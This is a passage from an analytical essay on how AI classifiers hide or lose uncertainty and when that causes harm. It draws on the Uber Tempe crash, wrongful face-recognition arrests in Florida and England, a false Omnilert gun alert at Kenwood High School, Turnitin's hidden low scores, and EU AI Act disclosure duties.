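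Keeping her earlier positions would have been more useful, because they showed her crossing the road however the software labeled her. Uber made this change after the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the crash data through the newer software, which identified her as a pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the earlier positions, because Uber had also taught the software to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, removed the one-second delay and made other changes.

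Uber could also have made the car slow down whenever the software couldn't consistently classify something in the road. A car that brakes without a visible reason may be hit from behind, and in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. But gentle braking is less risky than the violent manoeuvres that Uber wanted to avoid. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed the delay, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

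The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause of the crash. It attributed that failure to her phone, which distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a video and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. She last looked down 6 seconds before the impact and did not look up until about 1 second before it. The board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time to stop.

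An earlier alert might have made the operator look up in time to stop the car. On the NTSB's figures, hard braking could have stopped it if she had started about 2 seconds before impact. An alert when the labels began to alternate, 3.8 seconds before impact, would have given her just under two seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking. But if every unsettled label set off an alert, operators would probably learn to ignore the alerts.

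The board also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works. It traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Other factors were the woman's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and Arizona's weak oversight of the testing.

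Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

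### At the display: a 93% match

Uber's planning software received too little information about uncertainty to use it. Police who use face recognition get a similarity score, but they can easily misread it. In August 2024, police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon, 52, of Fort Myers, on suspicion of trying to lure a young girl at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that police had run grainy surveillance pictures through face recognition software, which gave Dillon's photograph a similarity score of 93%. A restaurant employee then picked his photograph from a line-up. Prosecutors dropped the case after he sent them text messages showing he had been at work that day.

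A similarity score measures how alike two pictures are. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, compares the lists and converts the result to a convenient scale. A score of 93% therefore doesn't mean a 93% chance that the pictures show the same person. That chance also depends on how many strangers would score as high, and so on how many photographs the software searches.

Suppose one stranger in a million would score 93% or higher against a particular grainy picture. Suppose also that the culprit's photograph is in the database and scores at least 93%.

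| Photographs of strangers in the database | Strangers expected to score 93% or higher | Share of such matches that show the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1 million | 1 | 50% |
| 10 million | 10 | 9% |

The last column is an average over many searches. A match with a score of 93% can be almost certainly right in one search and probably wrong in another. If the culprit isn't in the database, every match is wrong. A blurrier picture can also raise the number of strangers who look similar enough to match.

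The line-up may not have independently confirmed the match. The software had searched a large collection for a face that looked like the man in the video. A witness who remembered that man would probably find the chosen face familiar, whether or not it was his. Counting the match and the witness as separate evidence makes the case look stronger than it is.

The surveillance pictures were probably ambiguous, since careful people could disagree about whether a grainy face matched a database photograph. The developers or the police could have estimated how often strangers score 93% on pictures of this quality. Showing the message "many strangers may score this high" would have described the uncertainty much better than showing "93%".

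It is less clear that a better display would have prevented the arrest, because police already had other reasons for doubt. The employee told them that the culprit was a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. A search of licence-plate scans did not find his car near the restaurant. Biometric Update notes that good police practice already rules out an arrest based on a face recognition match alone. A clearer display might have persuaded an officer to check Dillon's whereabouts or a judge to refuse the warrant, but a police force that ignores its own rules might also ignore the display.

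### When the warning is already there

The arrest of Alvi Choudhury in England shows that a general warning can achieve little. Facial recognition software matched a man filmed during a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes with Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer who lived about 100 miles away in Southampton. Police held Choudhury for almost ten hours. *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council had already told forces to treat matches as intelligence, not fact.

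Thames Valley Police, who investigated the burglary, said they had followed this principle and that the arrest was based on the investigating officers' own visual comparison after the match. Choudhury says that the man in the footage looked about ten years younger, had lighter skin and had no beard, and that the officers who came to interview him said they knew from the pictures that he wasn't the suspect. If so, anyone who looked carefully before the arrest could have seen that the match was wrong.

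The database photograph may help explain the mistake. Police took it in 2021, when they wrongly arrested Choudhury after he was attacked on a night out as a student. The old photograph could have looked more like the younger man in the footage than Choudhury himself did. The officers also made their comparison after the software had suggested him, so it wasn't an independent check.

"Treat this as intelligence" applies equally to every match, so an officer can't tell from it which matches are more likely to be wrong. Research commissioned by the Home Office had found that, at certain settings, the software produced false positives for 5.5% of Black faces, 4.0% of Asian faces and 0.04% of white faces. If these rates apply to each search, 1,000 searches for Asian faces would produce about 40 false matches, while 1,000 searches for white faces would produce fewer than one.

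A warning with these figures would have given the officers a reason to be especially careful with this match. Wilding and Booth report that the figures became public in December, the month before the arrest, so the police could have included them. But the officers already had a general instruction to doubt the match and two pictures that, by Choudhury's account, clearly showed different people, so a number may not have changed their decision. Experiments on overreliance have found that people often follow wrong advice even when it comes with a warning.

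### Between people: the Kenwood alert

The cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, are connected to Omnilert, a commercial gun-detection system. On 20 October 2025, it flagged a 16-year-old student holding a bag of crisps while waiting with friends after football practice. School safety staff correctly judged that there was no threat and cancelled the alert within two minutes, but that information was lost, and armed police still came and handcuffed him.

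The sequence below follows Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), with details from Matthews's *What is Omnilalert?* (2026).

| Time | What happened | What the next person learned |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's software flagged a possible gun, and its monitoring staff forwarded the alert | There may be a gun |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | School safety staff and a police representative reviewed the pictures and cancelled the alert | There is no threat |
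| 7:17 p.m. | The principal, who had seen the alert but not the cancellation, contacted the police officer assigned to the school | There may be a gun |
| After 7:17 p.m. | That officer called the local police station | Someone suspicious has a weapon |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived | |

The officers who arrived were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The message no longer included the cancellation or the original doubt.

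According to The Banner, a Maryland news organisation, the state's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that the software had reacted to the position and movement of the student's hand as well as to the bag. He was holding something near his hip or pocket that extended slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert's spokesperson also blamed the way the light fell on the bag. The image may therefore have been ambiguous at first glance, but the trained staff who looked at it quickly agreed that it showed no threat.

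The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector found that doing this on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal said they noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking with police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

Baltimore County Public Schools say that central safety staff, not the principal, decide whether to call the police, and that other staff receive alerts only for awareness. Fifteen people got the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Each extra recipient created another way for a cancelled alert to reach officers on patrol. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector also found that the school system loses control of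 alerts once the police are involved.

A better confidence score would not have solved this problem and could have made it worse. The students' lawsuit alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. According to the inspector's figures, reported by Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the school system required a call to the police. Of every 10,000 flagged objects, therefore, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than 4 required a call to the police.

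If 90% was a typical score for a forwarded alert, these figures show that it was a very poor guide to whether the police were needed. Other alerts may have had lower scores, though. The figures also don't prove that the software was wrong 99% of the time, because some alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. A more useful message for the principal would have been "Fewer than one in 100 forwarded alerts has needed the police." Looking at the picture would still have been reasonable, since people could die if a real gun was missed.

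The most useful message was that trained staff had already looked and found no threat. If the principal had seen it, there would have been no reason to call. The system could have made this message much harder to miss by replacing the original picture with the word "cancelled" as soon as staff rejected the alert, instead of sending a separate text. The inspector recommended that staff use Omnilert's app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that the school system review how many people receive alerts and hold training twice a year. The inspector could not confirm that everyone had attended the original training because there were no attendance records.

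Four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual officials on 17 November 2026. *Omnilert*, a page by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, says the students want compensation and a court order against using the system until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review. The software may have worked as designed, but the alert's design also affected what the principal saw.

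### When silence looks like safety

A gun detector that sends no alert can also hide uncertainty. Matthews describes another lawsuit against Omnilert, over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. The suit alleges that the system was running but failed to identify the attacker's handgun before shots were fired, and that the company did not adequately disclose how camera position, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit what the system can detect. No court has established these claims.

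If a camera has a clear view of a corridor with no gun in it, the system sends no alert. It also sends no alert if a gun is under a coat or too far away to recognise. Staff who see only alerts can't tell these situations apart, and a long period without alerts might make them think the building is safer than it is.

A per-image confidence score wouldn't help much, because the system can't label a gun that the camera doesn't capture. The school needs to know beforehand which places and situations the system covers poorly, so that it can move cameras or assign staff there. No one can say whether this would have changed anything at Antioch without knowing what the school would have done with the information and whether the gun was ever visible in time.

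### When hiding a score is safer

Showing people more of a classifier's output can also cause harm. Turnitin's software, which many universities use to check essays, estimates how much of an essay a language model wrote. If the estimate is between 1% and 19%, the report shows an asterisk instead of the number, because false positives are more common in that range. Hiding the number from teachers probably protects some students from false accusations.

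The score, like the 93% match, is easy to misread. A score of 15% means that the software attributes 15% of the text to a language model, not that there is a 15% chance that the student cheated. Someone who treats any number above zero as evidence of cheating may accuse a student because of a few ordinary sentences.

Suppose 100 essays receive a low score and 80 of their authors wrote every word themselves. A teacher who accuses all 100 students will falsely accuse 80. If the software hides these scores and the teacher therefore does nothing, 20 students get away with using a language model, but no one is falsely accused. For a university that thinks a false accusation is at least as bad as a missed case, hiding the scores is better.

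The answer changes if the teacher asks all 100 students for drafts or talks with them about their essays, because the teacher could then use the low scores to decide where to look. As with other referrals, this works only because the drafts contain information that the essay lacks. It also takes up innocent students' time and worries them, and some of them won't have kept drafts.

An asterisk is an imperfect compromise because it still shows the teacher that the software found something, which may be enough to create suspicion. The cut-off also makes an essay at 19% look very different from one at 20%, though the estimates are almost the same. Hiding low scores does not prevent false positives above the cut-off, where a precise number may look more reliable than it is.

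### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including those that identify people by their faces, to come with instructions for the organisations that use them. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and which known circumstances can reduce its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well it works for particular groups, so a supplier might have to disclose differences like those the Home Office research found. The instructions must also help users interpret the output, but the Act doesn't expressly require a confidence score with each result.

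For face identification, the Act also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police where it would be disproportionate. A second check could catch a careless comparison, but two officers who look at the same outdated photograph might make the same mistake. Organisations that use certain high-risk systems to help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are using such a system.

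Under the Act, most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and education. The Tempe crash, the two arrests and the Kenwood alert all happened outside the EU, so the Act would not have governed them whatever its start date.

The duties also mainly concern what a supplier tells the organisation that buys the system. At Kenwood, the principal could still have missed the cancellation even if the school system had a perfect manual.

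### Cause or accompaniment

To judge whether suppression caused the harm, we can ask whether the harm would still have happened if someone had received different information but had the same training, habits and tools. At Kenwood, different information would very probably have prevented it. The police came because the principal reported a gun, and the principal would have had no reason to report one had they known that safety staff had found none.

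Expressing uncertainty in more detail probably would not have been enough in Choudhury's case. The officers had been told not to treat the match as fact, and they had the pictures to check it. More detail might have made them look again, but they had already disregarded a good reason for doubt. Dillon's case is somewhere in between. The number police saw was misleading, but they should have hesitated anyway because of the distance from his home and the lack of other evidence.

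Lost information was a cause of the Tempe crash, but not the main one. If the software had kept the woman's earlier positions, it would have been much more likely to predict that she would cross the car's path. An attentive operator or the Volvo's own brakes could also have prevented her death. But just replacing each label with accurate probabilities for the same labels might have changed nothing, because none of the likely labels led the software to predict that she would cross.

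Hiding or losing a classifier's uncertainty causes harm when whoever acts on the output would have chosen a better option had they known about the uncertainty. It isn't the cause of the harm if they ignored equally good reasons for doubt that they already had, or if knowing about the uncertainty wouldn't have pointed to a better action.

Developers must choose what to show before they know which cases will go wrong, so they also need to consider how that choice affects the cases that would have gone right. Making a cancellation impossible to miss affects only alerts that trained staff have already rejected, so it can do harm only if the staff were mistaken. Attaching a low score to every gun alert would also affect alerts about real guns, and a few seconds of doubt about one of those could matter more than a hundred false alarms.
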